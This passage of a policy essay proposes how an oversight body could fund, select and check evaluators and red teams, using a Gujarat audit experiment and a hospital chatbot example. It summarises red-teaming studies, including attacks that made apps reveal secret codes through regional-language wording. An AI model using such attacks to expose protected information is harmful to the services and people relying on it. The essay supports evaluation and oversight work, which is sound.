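About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because wastewater was cleaner. Air pollution showed no clear change. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of this difference comes from a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. Capping those readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons to think the readings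 were genuine. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

The experiment can't show which part of the package caused the effects, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers had not randomised them. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still skip the work. If plants chose their own auditors, the auditors would still have a reason to be known as lenient, even with back-checks. The researchers cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

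### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors needed certificates, faced rotation limits and could lose their licences, and many still filed false readings. Several of the new American laws set up a similar system, since they license or register AI evaluators but let the developer choose among them. More encouragingly, Gujarat audit firms that worked both for plants that chose and paid them and for plants that did not reported more accurately in the second case. An oversight body may therefore be able to get honest work from existing evaluators by changing who picks and pays them.

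Random assignment will be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. Only a few organisations can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, and one of them may have a conflict of interest. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's books. For AI, an assignment of two or three years, followed by compulsory rotation, would let evaluators reuse what they learn. It would also stop a developer from getting rid of a critical evaluator after one report.

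The biggest difference is that red-teaming can't be checked by repeating a measurement. A college in Gujarat could take another sample from the same outlet and compare the two numbers. But two honest red teams can attack the hospital's chatbot for a week and find different failures, so a gap between their reports doesn't prove that either team distorted its results.

A checker can still repeat some of the work by rerunning the logged attacks on the same version of the chatbot, or by rescoring the saved replies without seeing the original scores. That would expose a false score, but not a lazy search for failures. To judge the search, the checker can compare the work with the pre-evaluation plan, or pay a second team to look for failures that the first one missed. If the first team missed a lot, that should lead to questions rather than a penalty. This checking requires the developer to keep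 the tested version available, because an updated chatbot may answer differently.

Honest reports also reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator acted on those that showed violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. During inspections, readings more than ten times the limit led to a closure warning or disconnection over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings just over the limit. This is probably why the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. Few AI laws penalize a bad red-teaming result. More honest evaluators could therefore produce better reports while the chatbot stays unsafe, unless a regulator or the hospital acts on them.

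### A pooled fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues describe a fund that would separate developers from evaluators in much the same way, but they model it on American regulators rather than on Gujarat. Lawmakers would first make companies pay in advance. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that support the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and AI companies would likewise pay for checks on products they profit from. Fees would depend on how many model families a company has, how often they change and how complex they are to assess, with a sliding scale for smaller firms. As the market grows, companies that use AI built by others would contribute too, so a hospital that uses a chatbot might pay as well as the chatbot's developer.

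A separate administrator under the oversight body would collect and spend the money. It would have its own governance, with no role for companies or evaluators. A public body would approve its budget and fees, and an outside auditor would check its accounts every year. Most of the money would pay for evaluations. The administrator would also make grants for training, shared methods and new evaluators, and keep a reserve for retests and incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the use of this reserve.

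To evaluate the hospital's chatbot, the administrator would invite bids, and evaluators would submit pre-evaluation plans stating the question, the version under test, the patients it affects, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. An allocation committee would oversee the selection. Companies and bidders could give technical advice but not vote. Bids would have to pass on technical quality, security, expertise and staffing before anyone compared prices. A cheap plan that attacked the chatbot only in English would therefore lose to a more expensive one that also used Spanish, if the committee counted Spanish as part of technical quality.

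If several bidders qualified, the administrator would rotate the work among them or choose competitively, without favouring those who already had contracts. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a required qualification, but couldn't ask for a different one in the hope of a more favourable report.

The winner would get paid in stages, such as after collecting the data, handing over evidence that others could inspect, and submitting the final assessment. It would have to use competent staff and either follow its plan or document and justify any change. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since a bounty on failures would encourage a team to count variations of one trivial flaw separately. Kalkar and colleagues would also withhold the findings from the administrator, in case seeing them affected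 its impartiality.

The Gujarat bonuses fit this rule because they rewarded auditors for matching the back-check, whether the plant was clean or dirty. An AI fund would struggle to pay for accuracy this way without a dependable second reading. Kalkar and colleagues would instead let the quality of an evaluator's past work influence which assignments it gets next.

Developers could fairly object that such a fund would make them let in evaluators they hadn't chosen, who might be careless with trade secrets. The oversight body would therefore have to vet evaluators' security before they could bid. A full tender could also take longer than the roughly two months between releases at the leading labs. The administrator could shorten the process by qualifying evaluators in advance and assigning each one to a developer for several releases.

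The design also has a weakness for evaluators. If one fund buys nearly all evaluations, its committee's ideas about good testing become the standard, and an evaluator who disagrees may run out of work. The grants for new evaluators would help a little. Publishing the reasons for each award would help more, because outsiders could then see whether unusual plans ever won. The oversight body would also be reviewing evaluators chosen by an administrator within the same body, which is a good reason to put the administrator somewhere else if the law allows it.

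### Other sources of money

Creating a compulsory fund takes legislation, so companies could start with a voluntary one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first money. That would be quick, and evaluators would no longer depend on a single company for funding. But the Forum belongs to the developers. Its 2025 report on outside assessment describes what member firms do "where appropriate", and they could likewise contribute to the fund only where they considered it appropriate.

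Donors already pay for some of the best-known work. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts access to their models and free credits for running them. This arrangement avoids the kind of fee that corrupted the Gujarat audits, but METR still needs the developers' cooperation. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. They also cite research on how depending on a company's infrastructure leads researchers to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when the company censors nothing.

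Tech Policy Press describes donor funding as unpredictable and too small to meet demand. Donors also have their own priorities, so one concerned mainly with pathogens may not fund tests of how a model answers questions about insulin. Some donors may own part of a developer, so an evaluator should disclose its large donors and their stakes in developers.

Governments can pay for evaluations out of taxes, as Britain does for UK AISI. A developer can't cut that budget, but ministers can, and taxpayers pay for checking a private product. Government and industry can also share the cost. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry, and its research and review committees judge projects independently of those sponsors and of each other.

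| Who pays | What the payer can do about an unwelcome report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | Hire someone else next time | Evaluators profit from being known as lenient |
| Donors | Stop giving when the grant ends | Money is unpredictable, and access still comes from developers |
| Government | Cut the budget or change the brief | Exposed to politics, and taxpayers bear the cost |
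| A voluntary industry pool | Contribute less or leave | Depends on the companies' goodwill |
| A compulsory pool | Lobby to change the law | Needs legislation and new institutions |

An oversight body whose powers come only from a contract can still adopt some features of the compulsory pool. The developer can pay several years' fees into a separate account in advance, as Meta did on a larger scale for its Oversight Board. The oversight body, not the developer, can then choose the evaluator from an agreed list and release each payment when the work arrives. The contract should also require the developer to name every evaluator it approached and explain why it dropped any of them, which would expose shopping around. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement for the same purpose.

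### Shares, side jobs and disclosure

A neutral source of money won't help much if the evaluator owns part of the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. Transluce's launch announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, along with a former acting director of CAISI. The evaluators thus have a large part in setting the rules they promise to follow. This may make the rules practical, but somebody else should decide whether an evaluator has met them.

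Under AEF-1, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. This rule could exclude some of the most knowledgeable testers, because people who have moved from a developer to an evaluator may still own shares in their old employer. They can still evaluate other companies' models. An oversight body should also ask about shares in rivals, because someone with a stake in one developer could gain from a harsh report on another.

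AEF-1 also covers the working conditions an evaluator needs to reach its own view. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, the evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and should ideally see its internals. It must have enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests, and must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. An evaluator that owns no shares in the developer would still fail the time requirement if it had only three days to test.

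Disclosure reveals relationships that a ban on equity misses. Under the American audit rules, an accounting firm must tell the client's audit committee in writing, at least once a year, about any relationship that could reasonably bear on its independence. Charnock and colleagues want developers and embedded evaluators to agree on independence terms before an assessment starts, and those terms could include a similar duty to disclose. For AI, the disclosure should also go to the oversight body, because the audit committee is part of the developer. It should cover fees, free credits, large donors, and staff members' past jobs and current job offers.

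Selling other services to the company being evaluated can also compromise an evaluator. After a wave of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of American listed companies from selling those companies certain other services, some of which could bring in more money than the audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar rule that would stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The rule would matter for Accenture, which set up an evaluation practice with Anthropic in September 2026, because consulting firms ordinarily sell advice.

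### One small circle

An evaluator could meet every one of these rules and still be too close to the developers. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, who say that evaluators and developers' staff know each other and often think alike about which AI risks matter. The researchers fear a "monoculture". The overlap extends to the papers on how to oversee AI. Four of the eight people who wrote the embedded-assessment paper by Charnock and colleagues also co-wrote the auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues, and Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI.

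Psychologists who studied accountants have argued that people deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial, however hard they try. The Gujarat results are partly reassuring, because the same auditors reported more truthfully after changes to how they were paid and checked. But those auditors were mostly hiding or skipping measurements they knew how to take. A shared outlook is a different problem, because evaluators who all think bioweapons are the real danger won't look for problems involving insulin, and a checker from the same circle won't notice the gap.

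A blanket ban on evaluators with past ties to developers would probably be impractical because so few people are qualified. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between industry and audit jobs. A cooling-off period addresses the conflict of interest of an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer soon, but it won't change anyone's view of which risks matter.

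Choosing checkers from outside this circle would help more. The Gujarat back-checkers came from engineering colleges that never competed for these audits. An AI oversight body could have university hospitals recheck medical evaluations and computer security firms recheck cyber ones. It could also use the fund's grants to train evaluators who have never worked at or with a frontier lab. These outsiders will know less about the models, so at least one experienced model tester should work with them. If evaluators and their checkers come from the same few employers and agree about everything year after year, the oversight body should suspect that the checks are no longer independent.

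### Reviewing the evaluators' work

Someone must decide which organisations may bid for evaluations and whether they do the work well. Kalkar and colleagues propose licensing evaluators for particular kinds of work, so an organisation approved to test AI tutors couldn't automatically test AI systems for cyberattack skills. A small firm could meet the quality requirements with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations rather than a compliance department. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose tiered certificates with specialist endorsements. For now, licences have to depend on things an oversight body can check, such as expertise and record-keeping, because the field has few validated methods to test applicants against.

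Reviews of finished evaluations can follow the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The PCAOB decides who may audit listed companies, inspects parts of those audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. Fees from listed companies and broker-dealers pay for it. However, companies still hire their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. A similar body for AI would therefore punish bad evaluations, but developers would still choose their evaluators.

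In Kalkar and colleagues' version, the oversight body would review some evaluations at random, all or some of the high-stakes ones, and any that drew a credible complaint. Random selection matters because an evaluator that can guess which reports will attract attention may take care only with those. Each review would end in one of three written decisions: accepted, accepted with corrections, or materially deficient. Evaluators would get a deadline to fix minor faults. Serious or repeated faults would stop an evaluator from receiving new assignments and put its licence under review.

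A review that relies mostly on the evaluator's files can miss a poor test that was carefully documented. A back-check repeats part of the work, and an oversight body that doesn't run tests would have to commission it from another evaluator. Rechecking every report would double the cost, so the body has to decide how many to recheck.

Suppose the oversight body rechecks 20% of reports, chosen at random, and a recheck always exposes a slanted report. Each slanted report then has an 80% chance of escaping detection. If an evaluator slants ten reports, the chance that all ten escape is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of catching the evaluator at least once is about 89%. A modest rate of checking can therefore deter a repeat offender, provided that the evaluator loses more from being caught once than it gains from slanting the reports.

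Both assumptions are less likely to hold in AI evaluation. If rechecks detect shading only half the time, which is plausible without a meter to read, each shaded report has a 10% chance of exposure, and the chance of catching an evaluator who shades ten reports drops to 65%. An AI evaluator may also write far fewer than ten reports a year. With four shaded reports and perfect rechecks, the chance of catching the evaluator is 59%. To get back to 89%, the body would have to recheck about 43% of all reports. A better rule for a small field is to recheck at least one report from every evaluator each year, chosen at random after the evaluator has submitted its work, and every report that clears a developer's most dangerous model for release.

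The Gujarat data suggest two warning signs that the oversight body can also look for between rechecks: a fee too low to pay for the work the report describes, and a cluster of results just inside the limit. If a developer's rules allow an attack success rate of up to 5%, and its evaluators keep reporting 4.6%, 4.8% and 4.7%, the body should rescore the replies behind those results first.

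## Reviewing what is tested

An honest, well-paid evaluator can still produce a misleading assessment of the hospital's chatbot if nobody told it to look for the failures that hurt patients. The oversight body should therefore review which failures will be tested for before testing starts, when it is still easy to add more.

### How teams choose targets today

Red-teaming practice varies widely. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared in 2024, a few teams had a specific objective, such as risks to national security, but most were looking for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some ran only one round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Of the 104 research papers in the same survey, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as leaking private data. The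 2026 study of instructions by Feffer and colleagues found similar variety across 228 exercises and methods, from an order to "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own subcategories.

At OpenAI, internal teams generally decide first what to test, according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Those teams see the early results and know how the model was built. They prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Outside experts can then expand or refine the list. But the company recruits those experts to fit the areas it has already chosen, so a chemist may add a chemical hazard that the staff missed but is unlikely to raise a risk in another field, such as medicine.

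Many testers take the harms they test for from someone else's data. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. Ten reused existing collections and usually adopted their categories of harm. One concentrated on illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Another, building a collection about stigma, kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Nineteen of the 22 tested single questions rather than conversations, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Most interviewees were academics, so company teams may work differently.

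Commercial pressure also affects what developers test. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit developer, said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Offensive content got the most attention. Interviewees said it is easier to measure than other social harms and more likely to embarrass the company.

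### Collecting the hazards

The oversight body should draw up its own list of hazards before it reads the developer's plan, because a reader who starts from the plan will mostly notice small omissions. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names useful sources. Signatories compile a list of risks from incidents, near misses and information from regulators, and the code suggests studying these risks through incident databases, expert panels and community consultations. The list always includes four risks, which the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the developer compiles the list, and the code covers only systemic risks, so bad insulin advice would probably not appear. An oversight body with a wider remit can use the same sources to find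 everyday harms.

Each source is incomplete. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites, classifies more than 1,400 incidents by type of risk. It includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and a patient who falls ill after stretching out her insulin may never connect her illness with the chatbot. Medicines regulators and poison centres know which mistakes kill people, whether or not a computer was involved, but may know little about chatbots. Patient groups know what their members ask, so the body should request real questions from them rather than a list of "AI risks". The developer knows what the system can do and has records of complaints and near misses that nobody outside has seen.

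Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 AI products, starts from a possible harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking what the system can do and where people will use it. There is probably little point in testing a small model with encoded attacks if it can't decode them. The same model poses a greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. The team also tests systems as ordinary users would, looking for failures they could run into by accident. This matters for a hospital, where most of the people at risk aren't attacking the system.

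Every entry on the list should state who could be hurt, how, and which part of the system would be at fault. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that many tests concentrate on the model and neglect the software around it, and that most are limited to English. An entry such as "privacy" would hide both gaps, unlike one such as "The chatbot shows a Spanish-speaking patient someone else's appointment."

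### Coverage of a health chatbot

In red-teaming, "coverage" means how much of a system's possible harm the tests reach. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the goal as a comprehensive view of the "harm surface". Nobody can measure that whole surface, but an oversight body can count how many of the hazards on its list have a planned test, and for which users.

Suppose the list for the hospital's chatbot has 12 hazards and there are three groups of users: adults who write in English, adults who write in Spanish, and under-18s. That makes 36 combinations of hazard and user group. The body gives a hazard a weight of 10 if it could kill or permanently injure someone, 3 if it could cause a treatable injury or a serious breach of privacy, and 1 otherwise. The developer plans to test nine combinations, all with adults who write in English.

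| Hazard | Weight | Adults, English | Adults, Spanish | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 10 | Tested | No | No |
| Emergency not recognised | 10 | No | No | No |
| Unsafe advice on making medicine last | 10 | No | No | No |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 10 | No | No | No |
| Another patient's records revealed | 3 | Tested | No | No |
| Common side effect left out | 3 | Tested | No | No |
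| Unproven remedy recommended | 3 | Tested | No | No |
| Wrong care for a minor wound | 3 | Tested | No | No |
| Insulting reply | 1 | Tested | No | No |
| Invented medical reference | 1 | Tested | No | No |
| Wrong appointment time | 1 | Tested | No | No |
| Advertising for a brand | 1 | Tested | No | No |

The developer's nine tests cover 25% of the 36 combinations. The weights add up to 56 for each of the three groups, or 168 in total, and the nine tests account for 26 of that, or 15%. A different plan with nine tests could check the four deadliest hazards for both groups of adults, and dangerous doses for under-18s. It would also cover 25% of the combinations, but 54% of the weight.

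Weighting also changes which gaps the body should press the developer to fill. Without weights, all 27 missing tests count equally, and the developer could raise its coverage to 33% by checking for insults, invented references and wrong appointment times in Spanish. Those three tests would raise weighted coverage only from 15% to 17%. Testing three deadly hazards it had skipped in English would raise weighted coverage to 33%. Eleven of the 27 gaps account for 77% of the missing weight.

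The weights are a judgment, and a later section discusses how the public might help rank harms. The body can check how much the weights affect the comparison by trying another set. With 5 in place of 10, the developer's plan covers 19% of the weight and the alternative covers 42%, so the alternative still covers much more.

Under the EU code, signatories estimate the probability of harm as well as its severity, but before release nobody has good figures for how often patients will ask about rationing insulin. Multiplying by the number of users would also rank teenagers and Spanish speakers lower just because there are fewer of them. A simple safeguard is to require tests of the deadliest hazards for every group. Here that takes 12 tests and covers 71% of the weight.

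A coverage figure also depends on how the list was drawn up. If the body counted single questions and long conversations separately, there would be 72 combinations, and nine single-question tests would cover 12.5% of them. A developer that wrote its own list could raise its figure by merging hazards. For the same reason, comparing percentages from developers with different lists makes little sense.

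The plan should also give the number of attempts or hours for each combination, because a few failed attempts show little. If ten attempts to get a dangerous dose all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. If 300 attempts all fail, the limit is about 1%.

### Additions, reasons and changes

The body then sends the developer its list of gaps, most important first. The developer must add each test or, as with any other comment, explain in writing why not. A good reason might be that the chatbot has no connection to patient records, or that another evaluator tested the same hazard on the same version last month. "Out of scope" is not an acceptable reason, because the developer set the scope. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey ends with questions for red-teaming organisers, including why they prioritised one vulnerability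 over others, and the body can ask the same about each omission. If the body is allowed to require only a few additions, it should choose the most important gaps.

Plans change once testing starts, often for good reasons, such as when a team finds a serious fault and wants to follow it up. The developer or evaluator should record the date of each change, who asked for it, what it replaced and why. The EU code already requires a similar log, with version numbers and reasons, when a signatory changes its safety framework. The body should look most closely at changes made after seeing results, since dropping a hazard after three bad answers would make the final report look better.

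A developer could also abandon a whole evaluation before anyone outside heard of it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest that public bodies could require developers to register certain internal safety evaluations in advance. An overseer could then ask what happened to a registered test that never produced a report.

### Leaving time for the unexpected

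An overly specific list of what to test keeps testers from noticing what it left out. But if their instructions are too vague, a system can look safe because nobody tried the hard cases.

In 2026 experiments by Feffer and colleagues, neither broad nor specific instructions always led to more successful attacks. An AI attacker told to look for physical harm in general succeeded in 13.9% of attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, but in 5.3% when told to look for a specific harm, making the poison ricin. This was apparently because the model's safeguards are strongest on such obvious dangers. Across all five models, though, the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, with a success rate of 22.7%, compared with 20.7% for the broadest. These figures measure how often attacks succeeded, so they are only indirect evidence about which instructions uncover unexpected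 kinds of failure.

The practical remedy is to reserve part of the testing time for open exploration, in which testers choose what to try. This can find things that no list would include. According to Ahmad and colleagues, red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Signatories of the EU code must include open-ended testing, but the clause requiring it sets no minimum, so a developer could satisfy it with a few hours of testing.

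Suppose the hospital's evaluator has 200 hours. It could keep 40 (20%) for exploration and spend the other 160 on all 36 combinations, with eight hours for each of the 12 that could kill someone, four hours for each of the 12 with a weight of 3, and 80 minutes for each of the remaining 12. The developer could object that its own plan gives each of nine combinations about 22 hours, and that some failures appear only after long work. That is a good reason to move hours between combinations, but not to leave 27 of them untested.

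No study has established that 20% is the right share, so the body should treat it as a starting point. It could schedule half the exploration before the testers see the hazard list, so that the list doesn't steer them, and half at the end, when they know which odd answers to pursue. The testers should log everything they tried, including what led nowhere. They also need enough time. Feffer and colleagues noted in 2024 that none of the six exercises they examined had combined a crowd of ordinary people with open instructions and generous resources. That combination might stop testers from settling for easy failures. If exploration keeps finding serious hazards that the list missed, the body should increase its share. If it finds nothing for several rounds, the body should try different testers before cutting the hours.

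Open-ended red-teaming is useful only if somebody acts on the findings. An example safety framework published by METR has one section on open-ended red-teaming and another on integrating the findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of zero on this integration because it mentioned early insights from red-teamers but no way to feed them into its risk analysis.

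### Who should develop the tests

Once the oversight body and the developer agree on a hazard, someone has to turn it into a test by writing the questions or tasks, working out how to draw out the model's capabilities, and drafting scoring rules. Whoever does this has a lot of influence over the result. For example, a test of "dangerous doses" that uses only textbook questions may miss how patients really write.

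Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements for developing tests. Government institutes can develop tests themselves, which protects classified information and keeps the work independent of companies, but is expensive. They can also work with hired experts, which requires more coordination. Grants to third parties encourage new methods and let several groups check each other's results, although the funder has less control over quality. Finally, developers can create the tests. They have the most expertise and access, but they also have an interest in a test that their model will pass.

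The memo proposes eight criteria for choosing between them. Four concern the risk: how specialised the knowledge is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and how strong the test writer's incentives are to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily an outsider can verify that the test works. The decision-maker first rules out anyone who can't do the job, then looks for whoever is fastest and sufficiently independent. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the decision-maker asks whether a public body would notice a test that didn't work.

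By this reasoning, government institutes should write tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, since the work may need secret information and deep access to the model. For tests of whether a model helps novices use public biological knowledge, the memo recommends paying several third parties, and perhaps also requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for cyberattacks that need only ordinary access.

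The sorting process is a proposal that nobody has tested. Staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK institute, all of which develop evaluations, helped write it. Speed and independence will often conflict, because the developer already has the model and the engineers. An oversight body that gives too much weight to speed will end up with developers writing most of the tests.

There is some evidence for giving outsiders a large share of the work. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully 186 launch reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, described tests for social harms such as bias and privacy. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The comparison overstates the outsiders' advantage, because the researchers found outside work by searching for evaluations of these subjects, whereas a developer that left a subject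 out scored zero. The study also found that outsiders can't supply some information, such as the working conditions of the people who label training data.

For the hospital's chatbot, pharmacists could write the dosage tests, and patient groups could word the insulin questions. The developer is the obvious choice to write the tests for leaked records, because it knows how the chatbot connects to the hospital's database, but an outsider should check that those tests catch a leak planted on purpose. The pharmacists should keep some questions secret so that the developer can't train the chatbot to answer them. Signatories of the EU code promise not to train models on outside evaluators' test runs without permission, and a contract could include the same promise.

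### Signs of a bad target list

One warning sign is a test plan that covers only what is easy to test. Software can catch an insulting reply, but judging advice on stretching out insulin takes a nurse or pharmacist. If nearly every planned test is scored automatically and the most serious hazards are missing, the planners probably chose tests for convenience. A large number of attacks can make such a plan look more thorough than it is. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that a widely used collection had more than 100 labelled harmful actions, but that most of its entries reworded the same ones.

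Hazards can also disappear from a developer's reports without explanation. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Meta may have kept testing for bias without reporting it, but outsiders can't tell. An oversight body can find out by comparing each test plan with the previous one and asking about every hazard that has been dropped.

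A list that never changes is just as suspicious. Some targets should stay the same so that the body can compare versions. But if the hospital connects the chatbot to its pharmacy so that patients can reorder medicines, and the hazard list doesn't change, probably nobody has considered how the new feature could harm them. The body can ask the developer which hazard it added most recently and why.

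## Reviewing who is on the red team

The hospital's test plan may now include questions in Spanish about making a month's insulin last six weeks. If the team is made up entirely of English-speaking engineers, they will probably run the questions through translation software, get a fluent answer and record a pass, because none of them can tell that the advice is dangerous. The oversight body therefore has to review the team as well as the targets, ideally before the evaluator hires anyone.

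### What to look for in a team

A red team needs both subject experts and skilled attackers. A pharmacist knows when a dose is too high, but few pharmacists know how to get a chatbot to recommend it. For a medical chatbot, the team also needs people who speak the patients' languages and know, for instance, which home remedies their families use. People who have lived through a harm often know how it starts. Someone who has rationed insulin can guess what a worried patient would type at the end of the month.

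Ties to the developer can help or hurt. A former employee may know where the weak spots are, but may not want to embarrass old colleagues.

Even a well-chosen team finds little without time and tools. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026, testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks, and the expertise organisers asked for ranged from none to a professional licence. Ahmad and colleagues write that how testers access the model affects what they can try. A programming interface lets them automate attacks, while the ordinary product shows them what users will see.

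### How much the team changes the findings

The clearest recent evidence is about language. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, brought together more than 80 testers from 14 Asian countries for a three-hour contest. They used both English and a language of their own country to attack seven simulated AI apps, each of which held a secret code. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates for four kinds of attack.

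| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent in unfamiliar wording | 48% | 59% |
| Exploiting how models split text into small units | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or local customs | 38% | 26% |
| Wrapping the request in another task | 46% | 47% |

The same people attacked in both languages, so the gaps don't come from some testers being more skilled than others, though people may attack more cleverly in their first language. The apps ran on two mid-sized open models, and the gaps may differ for the largest commercial ones.

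IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a summary of early results, reports that a tester working in English needed 58 techniques and just over an hour to make one app reveal its secret. In Khmer, the same app revealed it as soon as the tester asked whether it knew any special words. Vietnamese testers did not get similar results when they tried their successful approach on apps in other languages, such as Malay. One foreign-language speaker on the team therefore can't stand in for speakers of other languages.

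The evidence on lived experience is thinner. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of universities in the capital. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini express that prejudice. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to call. Several based attacks on their own experiences. For example, one who had worked as a private tutor asked for a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor from a regional university, then mocks the tutor to a friend.

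The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that outsiders would have found less. Participants who were more sensitive to bias had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49), but participants scored their own attacks, so the more sensitive ones may simply have counted more replies as harmful. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people from a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Lived experience affects how testers judge a reply, and it may also affect which replies their attacks produce.

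Kim and colleagues cite work on medical chatbots in which health professionals on red teams identified critical clinical risks that technical teams had missed. The hospital would most like to see a comparison of pharmacists, patients and engineers who each had the same number of hours with the same chatbot, but none of these studies made one.

The size of a red team is a poor measure of its strength. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early Anthropic exercise in which about 50 of roughly 300 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some were much better at attacking than others. An oversight body should ask how many hours each person worked, since a developer could advertise a team of 300 when 50 people did most of the work.

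### When the attacker is an AI system

AI models now do much of the attacking, and they don't need rest or psychological support. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security puzzles hosted by their company, Dreadnode. People who automated at least some of their attacks on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who typed every attack by hand. But on some puzzles that called for creativity, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

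Users chose whether to automate, and people who can write attack programs are probably better attackers anyway. "Automated" also covered any program, not just AI models. The data end in March 2025, and AI attackers have become much more capable since then. But software could check the answers to these puzzles. An automated attacker sending questions about insulin has no such check unless someone who understands diabetes has defined what a dangerous answer looks like.

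*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why it is hard to compare human and automated attackers. Open contests attract many beginners, so the average human success rate understates what a skilled team can do. Automated attackers may make orders of magnitude more attempts, so they can find more breaks, or find them faster, even with a low success rate per attempt. An oversight body will learn more by comparing which flaws each found in the same number of days, including those only one of them found.

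When an AI does the attacking, reviewing who is on the red team means looking at who set up the AI. Feffer and colleagues found that the instructions alone can change an AI attacker's success rate. For example, attackers succeeded less often when their instructions explicitly defined the harm. They conclude that people are still part of an automated process, because a person chooses the framing.

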